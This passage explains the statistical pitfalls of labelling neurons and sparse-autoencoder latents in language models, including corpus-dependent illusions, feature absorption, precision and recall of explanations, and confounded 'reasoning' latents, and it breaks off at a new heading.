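For neuron 221, the paper's main example, the top sentences from the Quora questions ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those from the Wikipedia passages open with a date and report an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium in 2006 or an RAF pilot's attack on a German bomber in 1940. Those from the novels describe characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher who looked at only one of these corpora would have found a consistent explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

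Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per annotated neuron across the four corpora, after merging patterns that meant the same thing. They call this an interpretability illusion because each apparent meaning disappears when the data change.

Random directions yield patterns as often as neurons do, so what causes the patterns probably has little to do with particular neurons. This weakens the argument that neuron 221 responds to all three kinds of sentence and that each explanation is therefore correct but incomplete. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the patterns.

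Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its position alone. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus and tend to be about different things. Merging the corpora would not solve the problem. The activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus and its top ten in another overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, a merged top ten would contain sentences from only one of the two corpora.

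Narrow corpora explain why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The proposed explanation for that is local clustering, meaning that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten towns furthest to the north-east of a country probably lie near one another and share a dialect, but "north-east" does not mean that dialect. Similarly, if an outlying question about song lyrics lies far along a direction, its neighbours will too.

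To test this, they compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the overlap was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local clustering. The difference supports clustering as a cause, but both overlaps are so small that "primarily" seems too strong.

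Some patterns evidently depended on the annotator. The six annotators each found an average of between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, and they disagreed on 38 percent of the random sets, compared with 8 percent of the neuron sets.

### Directions that keep their meaning

The same paper contains evidence that some directions do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted all the sentences in a corpus, not just the top ten, by a neuron's activation. They divided the sentences into five equal groups and counted how often a given word or punctuation mark occurred in each. If the count rose or fell steadily from the first group to the last, they called that neuron-token pair monotonic. Five counts in random order would be monotonic 2 times in 120, or 1.7 percent of the time.

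They tested 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. In any single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of the pairs were monotonic, far more than the 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent were monotonic in all four, but the 1.7 percent chance rate doesn't apply to that figure because it is for a single corpus. In 1.6 percent of pairs, the count moved in the same direction in all four corpora. If the corpora were unrelated, their separate rates would produce such agreement in only about 0.06 percent of pairs. The observed figure is about 25 times that, which is good evidence that part of what these neurons track does not depend on the corpus.

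The tokens that most often behaved this way were quotation marks, "can", "is" and "are", followed mainly by other common verbs and function words. None of them resembles "the meaning of song titles". So there were stable directions, but they mostly involved very common features of language, which someone reading ten striking sentences would probably overlook. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to sentences involving several concepts at once. The top sentences of a direction that encodes one concept may therefore also share other, more noticeable concepts.

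### Ten out of ten

Suppose that someone avoids the problem of strange top examples by picking ten texts at random from all those on which latent 5,210 is active. The explanation, fixed beforehand, fits all ten. How often might it still fail? If it fails on a share e of the activating texts, the chance that it fits all ten is (1 − e)<sup>10</sup>. This chance drops to 5 percent at

$$e = 1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26.$$

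If an explanation fits all ten texts, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only exception rates above about 26 percent. An explanation that is wrong for one activating text in five could still pass. With 40 random texts and no failures, the limit would be about 7 percent, and with 100 it would be about 3 percent.

Even these modest guarantees require a random sample, and the top-activating examples are not one. Suppose latent 5,210 is active on 10,000 texts. In 1,000 of them, somebody postpones an event. In the other 9,000, somebody moves an object backwards, as in "she pushed her chair back", and the latent activates less strongly. The top ten examples will all be about postponement, although that explanation covers only a tenth of the texts that activate the latent. If ten of the activating texts were chosen at random, the probability that all would be about postponement is 10<sup>−10</sup>.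 Ten matching examples are therefore very strong evidence against a second group this large if they were drawn at random, but no evidence against it if they are the top ten.

Top examples can also be outliers. In the Quora corpus, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Leaving out the most distant sentences did not remove the illusion, so outliers are not its only source.

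Paulo and colleagues compared explanations of SAE latents written from top examples with explanations written from the whole range of activation. Those written from top examples were more concise and better at rejecting texts on which the latent was inactive, but they recognised fewer of the activating texts and got worse faster as activations became weaker. Anyone who also scored them only on top examples would have missed this. Explanations written from the whole range, however, were sometimes too broad to be useful.

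Weak activations also contain some signal. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, described earlier, accuracy was 78 percent with snippets from the strongest tenths of the activation range, compared with 65 percent overall. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75 percent even with weak activations. Some latents therefore keep a recognisable pattern over their whole range, but top examples alone don't show which ones.

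A researcher can deliberately sample examples with weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the explainer up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range.

### Testing an explanation on the examples that suggested it

The 26 percent limit also depends on the assumption that the explainer chose the explanation before seeing the examples. Normally the explainer reads the examples first, considers various descriptions and returns one that fits. Because it chooses the description for fitting those examples, the fit can't also be used to test the description.

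A description that fails on 26 percent of a latent's activating texts has a 5 percent chance of fitting all ten texts in a random sample of them. If the explainer can choose among 20 such descriptions, and their successes are independent, the probability that at least one fits all ten is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. Real descriptions overlap, which lowers the probability, but a language model can draw on far more than 20.

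Brain researchers had the same problem. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of interpretability, analyses that were not independent of one another produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The paper makes the general point that when the data do not determine a single explanation, a false one becomes more likely to fit as the set of candidates grows larger and more complex.

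### Choosing one latent from many

Selection also happens among latents. An auditor who wants to monitor deception might search a dictionary for a latent whose top examples involve deceiving someone. Suppose the dictionary has 73,728 latents, exactly one represents deception, and each of the others has a 1 percent chance of having top examples that look like deception. The auditor should expect

$$0.01 \times 73{,}727 \approx 737$$

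false finds and at most one true one. Bayes' rule leads to the same result. The likelihood ratio is 100, which was enough to turn even odds into 99 percent in the table above. But the prior odds for any given latent are now 1 to 73,727, so the odds after a match are 1 to 737.

The usual warning about such searches is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration using a version of BERT with random weights. Some of the many combinations of layer and direction correlated, at the conventional 5 percent significance level, with whether a film review was positive.

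A correction for the number of tests would probably have removed those correlations, as the paper says. For the auditor's search, the simplest correction would require the chance of a false match to be below 0.05/73,728, or about 7 in ten million. But if similar texts cluster at the end of every direction, the real chance of a match is much higher than it would be for random texts, and no correction based on random texts will fix that. Under the random-text assumption, which was the mistake in the calculation at the beginning of this section, a concept found in 1 percent of texts has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> of matching all ten top examples, so any fairly rare concept seems to pass easily. According to the same paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

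For each of many classification tasks, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) considered 128 leading latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 and picked the one that did the task best on its own. Some of the selected latents made sense. For example, the best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male responded to "references to female individuals". Others seemed unrelated to the subject of their task, and some had incorrect explanations. Being the best of many latents on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents what the dataset is about.

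*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to choose among 512 latents of a small language model in a sentiment task. The method gives each latent an artificial copy with similar statistics but no extra information about the answer, and keeps only latents that clearly outperform their copies. This limits the expected share of kept latents that don't help to predict sentiment. One of the strongest latents was active on 74 percent of the inputs, so naming it after its ten top examples would still be risky.

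### What fresh examples repair

Held-out examples are ones that nobody used to write the explanation or choose the latent. They solve the problem of reuse because the explanation can fail on them. If the researcher draws them at random from the latent's whole activation range, the earlier limits also become valid, so 50 activating texts without a failure rule out exception rates above about 6 percent.

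Held-out data also helps rule out latents that passed the first test by chance. If each of the 737 false finds has an independent 1 percent chance of passing a second test, about 7 will pass it, and a third test will usually eliminate those. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows this approach with a model of data from a particle detector. On the data used for the search, one latent separated two classes of event with an area under the ROC curve of 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out data the figure was 0.840, whereas it should have fallen if the latent had only been lucky in the search.

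But the calculation for repeated tests assumes that false matches are accidents that do not recur, whereas matches caused by clustering in a corpus can recur. Further Quora questions with high activations on neuron 221 would probably also have been about songs, so a held-out test on Quora would have supported the explanation. Similarly, in the word counts, about a quarter of the pairs showed a steady trend throughout a single corpus, but few kept it across all four. Fresh examples from the same corpus therefore test only whether an explanation holds in that corpus.

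Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on other corpora. Shi and colleagues agree that this can expose a description that holds only for one corpus, but add that it does not show whether the model uses the direction.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested SAE latents by changing the form of the text while keeping its meaning. Serbian suits this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one script into the other without loss. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B and its SAEs. The test covered latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia explanations described a subject rather than a form of words.

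At the deepest layer tested, these latents were inactive on 7 percent of reworded English sentences and 30 percent of Serbian ones. Part of this gap comes from the design, because Karne selected latents that were active on the English originals. That selection does not bias the comparison between the Serbian scripts, where the latents were inactive on 26 percent of sentences in Latin letters and 35 percent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, so some latents counted as inactive may have been active earlier in it.

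This failure is milder than neuron 221's. The explanations did not turn into unrelated ones in Serbian, and in a manual check of some of the missed latents, the explanations were largely accurate for the latents' own top examples. One latent explained as "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Testing on more held-out English examples would not have revealed this.

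## Explanations that are broader or narrower than the latent

The latent explained as "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a sentence that fits its explanation. A latent can also be active on texts that do not fit its explanation. Explanation precision and explanation recall measure these two errors separately, whereas an automated score combines them into a single number.

### Counting the two errors

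If E is the set of texts that fit an explanation and A is the set of texts that activate the latent, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|A|}.$$

The table gives invented counts for latent 5,210 and the explanation "verbs for moving an event to a later time", over a million texts.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fits the explanation | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
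| Text does not fit | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 800/2,000, or 0.40, and recall is 800/1,000, or 0.80. The low precision means that the explanation is too broad. Perhaps the latent responds to postponed matches and flights but not to postponed weddings. Because recall is below 1, the explanation is also slightly too narrow, perhaps because the latent responds to some cancellations. Researchers often combine the two measures in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.53 here.

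Some papers measure how well a latent detects a concept. A latent's sensitivity is the share of texts containing the concept that activate it, which corresponds to the explanation's precision. Its specificity, in these papers, is the share of its activating texts that contain the concept, which corresponds to the explanation's recall. Papers that treat the latent as a classifier reverse the terms, calling sensitivity "recall" and specificity "precision". Below, precision and recall always refer to the explanation.

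### Why broad explanations score well

Suppose a scorer applies the explanation of latent 5,210 perfectly in a detection test with random inactive texts. It marks 80 percent of the active texts as matches and rejects 99.9 percent of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. A much vaguer explanation that fits 80,000 texts, including the same 800 active ones, would lower precision from 0.40 to 0.01 but balanced accuracy only to 0.86. Halving the original explanation's recall would lower balanced accuracy to 0.70. Balanced accuracy depends little on precision here because it divides the false matches by the number of inactive texts, which is nearly a million.

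Gao and colleagues criticize OpenAI's original simulation score because it can give high scores to explanations that are too broad, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) repeats the criticism. Their example is a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score, because random texts seldom contain the word.

They add that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become sparser and more specific. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains "stop" and one in 20,000 contains "don't stop" or "can't stop". For a latent that fires only on those two phrases, the explanation "the word stop" has a precision of 0.05. If a larger dictionary has a latent for a special use of "don't stop" that occurs in one text in 200,000, the same explanation has a precision of 0.005. In both cases, only about 0.1 percent of inactive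 texts contain "stop", so the detection score stays at about 0.9995.

Using more random texts helps little. The explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" from Huang and colleagues has a recall of 1 but a precision of only about 0.5, and OpenAI's five random texts would almost never reveal the mistake. If "2001" appears in 0.1 percent of texts, as before, the ten random sequences in *SAEBench* (2025) have a 1 percent chance of including it, and the 100 inactive texts that Paulo and colleagues use have about a 10 percent chance. A tester would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95 percent chance of including it. Even if one of 100 inactive texts did contain "2001", a perfect balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.995.

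Gao and colleagues found precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the scorer. They switched to explanations that are short patterns of tokens and wildcards, which can be matched without a language model. Their software cuts each of up to 16 activating texts down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then replaces any token that makes no difference with a wildcard. The pattern for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the pattern for another had 0.06 and 0.05. The second latent may still be meaningful, because token patterns can't express most abstract concepts.

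### Precision and recall of the best neuron explanations

Huang and colleagues measured precision more directly by generating texts that fit the explanation instead of relying on existing text to contain them. Roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons, the top 0.6 percent, had GPT-4 explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of these. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. In a manual check, over 95 percent of these sentences were valid. For recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them.

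Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the sentences that should have activated a neuron did not. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the sequences that activated a neuron lay outside its explanation. Average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly chosen explanations, so the explanations did contain information about the neurons. The neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, explained as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", was active on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist".

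F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so among these 300 neurons a higher score did not indicate a better explanation. But all of their scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. An explanation with a score of 0.9 may still be better than one with a score of 0.2.

The recall figure may also be somewhat too low, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Some of the sequences the explanations missed may have activated their neurons only weakly. For a neuron said to respond to colour words, the precision figure gives "magenta" the same weight as "pink", although "pink" is far more common. These choices affect the exact numbers but would not explain why a neuron said to respond to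 days of the week does not respond to "Thursday".

One possible defence is that a concept is spread over several neurons, each of which covers part of it. To test this, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations, and F1 rose to 0.73. But a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations added little. (A separate intervention experiment in the same paper asks whether the model uses these neurons.)

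*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It selected the tenth of neuron descriptions with the highest simulation scores and measured their purity, which is high when a neuron's strongest activations all fall on texts with the described concept. Purity is therefore close to explanation recall. The top tenth had slightly worse purity than the neurons overall. This is compatible with the criticism that simulation scores depend mostly on recall, because a score can reflect recall only on the activating texts in its own test set.

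### Latents that miss texts like their own examples

Low precision has two possible causes. The explanation may be too broad, in which case a narrower one would raise precision. For example, Puri and colleagues describe a unit that has the description "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". The other possibility is that the latent has gaps, so that it responds to most cases of a concept but misses others for no apparent reason. A test that relies on an explanation can't be used to distinguish between these causes.

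For each latent, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short activating texts, ten of them top-activating, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active. In early trials, they also gave the generator an automated explanation of the latent, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it, so they left explanations out. They believe the explanations were sometimes too general.

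They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose explanations had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts that resembled their own examples, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth.

GPT-4.1-mini might have failed to reproduce whatever the latents respond to. To check, human annotators compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring latent with that latent's real examples, without knowing where any text came from. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the latent. The latents may still respond to some property that people don't notice, but either way the explanation would mislead a person who relies on it.

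Six percent of high-scoring latents is a small share, but it probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents, which had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that depend on longer context, which often stopped responding when the software shortened their examples. These filters removed 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and from 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller dictionaries, across seven types of SAE.

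### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause of such gaps. It studies latents that seem to respond to the first letter of a word, because first letters are easy to check. Latent 6510 in one of Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B appears to represent words that start with S, and it detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word.

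Another latent, 1085, is active on "short" and its variants. To test whether it also carries the information about the letter S, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that best separates words with S from other words. Latent 1085 points in that direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the latent's S component.

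Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption: a specific latent takes over some of the cases of a general one. It arises because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose the model has a direction s for "starts with S" and a direction c for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short" the activations contain s + c, and on any other S-word they contain s without c. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and consider two latents with these directions:

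| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | s − δc | s |
| Specific latent | c | c + δs |

On an S-word other than "short", the general latent has activation 1 and the specific latent has 0, which rebuilds s exactly. On "short", the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder produces

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (c+\delta s) = s + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the activations on "short" sum to 2 − δ. A penalty on that sum therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the general latent is inactive on "short". A penalty on the number of active latents is also lowest at δ = 1, where one latent is active instead of two.

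The researchers confirmed this with a small SAE trained on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents per token. It could therefore explain part of the decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found. They also found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents, which is consistent with absorption being less common in those SAEs.

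Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, which studies SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each token. They checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on paraphrases of it. For rarely active latents, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, but it barely changed with dictionary size. They suggest that with a larger k, many of these latents barely rank in the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Some of these losses may be correct behaviour, since a latent for the word "short" should become inactive when a paraphrase uses "brief" instead. Their largest dictionary had only 12,288 latents, so the result does not rule out a size effect between 65,000 and a million. How the number of active latents affects sensitivity remains unsettled.

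Absorption is hard to notice when reading explanations because latent 6510's activating examples all start with S, which fits the explanation. The evidence against the explanation is text that starts with S but doesn't activate the latent, so it never appears among these examples.

### Choosing texts that can expose the errors

A tester has to look for texts on which the explanation and the latent might disagree. The table lists four kinds.

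| Texts in the test | Sign of an error | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Written to fit the explanation | Latent is inactive | Explanation too broad, or gaps in the latent |
| Written to resemble activating examples | Latent is inactive | Gaps in the latent |
| Inactive texts that are close to activating ones | Explanation fits them | Explanation too broad, or gaps in the latent |
| Random activating texts from the whole activation range | Explanation does not fit them | Explanation too narrow |

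Hard negatives are inactive texts that resemble activating ones. For the "don't stop" unit, "the bus stop is closed" is a hard negative. If half of the inactive texts in a detection test contain "stop" in some other phrase, a scorer given the explanation "the word stop" wrongly marks all of those texts as active, and its balanced accuracy drops from nearly 1 to 0.75.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find hard negatives by selecting inactive sentences for their similarity, and report that these falsify explanations more effectively. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead looks for texts that activate a latent with a similar direction. This method might also reveal absorption, because an absorbing latent contains part of the general latent's direction. But latent 1085 contains so little of the S direction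 that a search for the most similar latents could miss it.

A score on hard negatives is useful for comparing explanations of the same latent if the tester uses the same texts for all of them. The score does not estimate precision in ordinary text, because the tester chose difficult texts. An explanation that fails on half of them may still be right about most of the texts matching it that a user would encounter.

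Generated positives, which are texts written to fit the explanation, test precision more directly. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one latent has a Neuronpedia explanation about web development instructions, but texts generated from that explanation did not activate it at all. Texts generated from a narrower explanation, which named the Dart programming language and some of its components, activated it strongly. Another latent had the explanation "third-person singular verbs", but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Both original explanations could easily have come from reading a list of activating examples.

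The "belt" description shows why testing on generated texts can reveal errors that testing on natural texts misses. When Puri and colleagues had a language model rate natural texts for the concept "belt", the description did well because the texts with strong activations mentioned belts. It did badly only when the model wrote new texts about belts, since few of these contained "under someone's belt".

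Puri and colleagues note that other researchers often use only 5 to 20 generated positives per unit, in rigid sentence forms. Even if a latent is active on all ten of ten positives, that rules out only gaps above about 26 percent, by the calculation in the previous section. A language model may also write mostly typical cases, but absorption can remove atypical ones too. Generated positives also can't show that an explanation is too narrow. If the Dart latent also responded to cooking recipes, testing it on texts about Dart would not reveal this. Finding that error requires a random sample of the texts that activate the latent.

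A 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describes explanations as hypotheses to test on held-out positives and hard negatives. It also mentions checking whether the same explanation fits unrelated latents, which requires no new texts. If "words about sport" fits thirty latents in a dictionary equally well, it is probably too broad for most of them.

### Whether stronger explainers solve the problem

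A better language model can avoid some mistakes. If all ten examples contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", it can give the narrower explanation from those examples alone. But it can't correct a mistake that only other texts would reveal. Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini as explainers, and gave both the same ten highest-activating sequences. Neither model received a text on which the latent was inactive, so neither could have discovered a gap like the one at "short".

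A larger model also does not necessarily give better explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the researchers trained several models to explain the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. The trained Llama 3.1 8B explained them better than a trained 70-billion-parameter model did. It also outscored the existing SAE labels used as the reference, which the researchers attribute to noise in those labels.

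Letting the explainer test its ideas is more promising. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations of a latent, tests them on the SAE and revises them based on the results. Testing gives it a chance to find texts that don't activate the latent, and proposing several explanations allows for latents that respond to more than one pattern. Ma and colleagues also report better explanations from a structured format and a tree-based explainer. The Dart and "Hates" examples show what such improvements can look like, but they are two cases chosen to illustrate the paper's own method.

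Training an explainer on one measure can make its explanations worse on another. The Llama descriptions that Puri and colleagues examined came from an explainer fine-tuned on descriptions optimised for simulation scores. When they instead prompted a model with top-activating texts, its descriptions were slightly worse for generating activating texts but clearly better on purity. Rewarding an explainer only when generated texts activate the latent creates the opposite incentive to the original score, because the explainer can score well by naming one narrow trigger and leaving out everything else that activates the latent.

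Better explainers can therefore reduce errors caused by poor descriptions, especially if they can run tests, but they can't fix gaps in the latent itself. An accurate explanation of latent 6510 would have to be something like "words that start with S, except 'short' and any others that more specific latents have absorbed", and someone would have to find those exceptions one at a time.

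## Explanations that name a property which merely accompanies the real trigger

An explanation can have high precision and high recall on ordinary text and still name the wrong property. Suppose that properties C and D nearly always occur together, and that a latent responds to D. An explainer who reads the activating examples will find C in almost all of them and may name the latent after C. Statisticians call this confounding. Unlike the coextensive concepts discussed earlier, C and D can be distinguished, but only by testing the latent on the few texts that have one property without the other.

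### Two properties that coincide in 98 percent of texts

In a hypothetical corpus, half of the texts show a writer reasoning through a problem and the other half are ordinary web pages. C is "the writer reasons through a problem", and D is "the text contains a planning phrase such as 'I need to'".

| Kind of text | Share of the corpus | A latent for reasoning | A latent for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
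| Reasoning with the phrase | 49% | Active | Active |
| Neither | 49% | Inactive | Inactive |
| Reasoning without the phrase | 1% | Active | Inactive |
| The phrase without reasoning | 1% | Inactive | Active |

The two latents behave identically on 98 percent of the texts. If the real latent responds to the phrase, the explanation "reasoning through a problem" still has a precision and recall of 0.98. A perfect scorer would give it a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 1 for the correct explanation. That difference of 0.02 is easy to miss when scorers make mistakes.

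The next table shows how many texts in a test would separate the two explanations.

| Test | Texts | Expected number that separate C from D | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating texts | 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Random activating texts | 40 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 active and 100 inactive texts | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Contrast cases | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Contrast cases are texts that have one property without the other, like those in the last two rows of the first table. Held-out examples from the same corpus can't replace them, because C and D coincide in 98 percent of those too. After fitting ten activating texts, the explanation has an 82 percent chance of fitting the next ten.

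A single contrast case might only reflect a gap in the latent, so a tester will want several. Suppose a latent behaves as its correct description predicts 90 percent of the time. Each contrast case that supports D then multiplies the odds on D by 9, and three multiply them by 729. A tester using ordinary texts needs about 150 of them to find three such cases.

### Labels that did not match what a latent sorted

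In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, GPT-4o's explanations for several of the latents that did best on a classification task did not match the task.

| Latent | What it classified | AUC | GPT-4o's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50817 | Italy or another country | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| 100153 | The United Kingdom or another country | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organisations |
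| 78823 | Clickbait or not | 0.967 | Specific events, activities or items in particular settings |
| 106376 | Topic of a news story (three tasks) | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |
| 105150 | Text by an AI or by a person | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |

The researchers conclude that latent 50817 responds to Italian concepts and that its explanation is wrong. Such an explanation could have come from top-activating examples that were lists of authors with Italian names. GPT-4o would then have described the lists correctly but missed the Italian names that distinguished them from other lists.

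The last two latents show that the classification task can mislead too. Latent 106376 also scored perfectly at recognising short texts, and the researchers conclude that it sorted the news stories by length. Latent 105150 responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The classifier used only the last token of each text, and in this dataset AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. Renaming this latent "AI-written text" because of its AUC would replace one wrong label with another. Likewise, an AUC of 0.989 does not settle whether latent 50817 responds to Italy or to Italian-looking spelling.

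GPT-4o described latent 122774 as responding to rooms in a house, particularly living rooms. This explanation seemed to fit, since the latent detected English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of over 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase itself in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. In the original data, the room and its English name always occurred together.

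### Latents that seemed to represent reasoning

The largest test of confounded explanations concerns reasoning. Several research groups had looked for latents that are more active on worked solutions than on other text, and had interpreted them as representing reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to words that accompany it. (Two of them also wrote the paper on hard negatives mentioned in the previous section.)

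They took reasoning texts from two datasets, one with solutions to 1,000 difficult mathematics problems and one with answers to about 6,000 questions on many subjects. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and articles. They used 1,000 texts from each source, cut to at most 64 tokens. For each latent they recorded the highest activation in every text and computed

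$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning texts} - \text{mean on other texts}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

This measure is Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the highest d as candidates. They repeated this for 22 configurations that differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking method. The 14 main ones used Gemma 3 in two sizes, at three layers each, and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

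This selection is prone to confounding, because mathematics solutions differ from web pages in subject, tone and layout as well as in reasoning. The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. In the six Gemma 3 settings, the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents, although latents for general reasoning should have ranked highly in both.

### Inserting trigger words

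For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into texts from the Pile, for instance three tokens at the start or a three-token sequence at a random position. A latent for reasoning should hardly respond, because adding three tokens to a web page doesn't add reasoning. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, with 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, and classified each latent by the largest d across the eight.

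| Configuration | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B, mathematics | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| All 14 main configurations together | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |

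The share of latents that respond to inserted words varies greatly between models. The abstract gives a range of 45 to 90 percent, which covers the main configurations and includes small effects. The range for large effects alone is 23 to 66 percent. In the two Gemma 2 models, which are not among the main configurations, at most 8 percent of candidates showed a large effect.

Picking the best of eight methods favours larger effects, but with 500 texts per group, chance alone would seldom produce even d = 0.2. A more serious limitation is that a latent can respond both to a word and to something else. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting words raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts. The inserted words evidently account for only part of the response to reasoning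 texts in many of these latents.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

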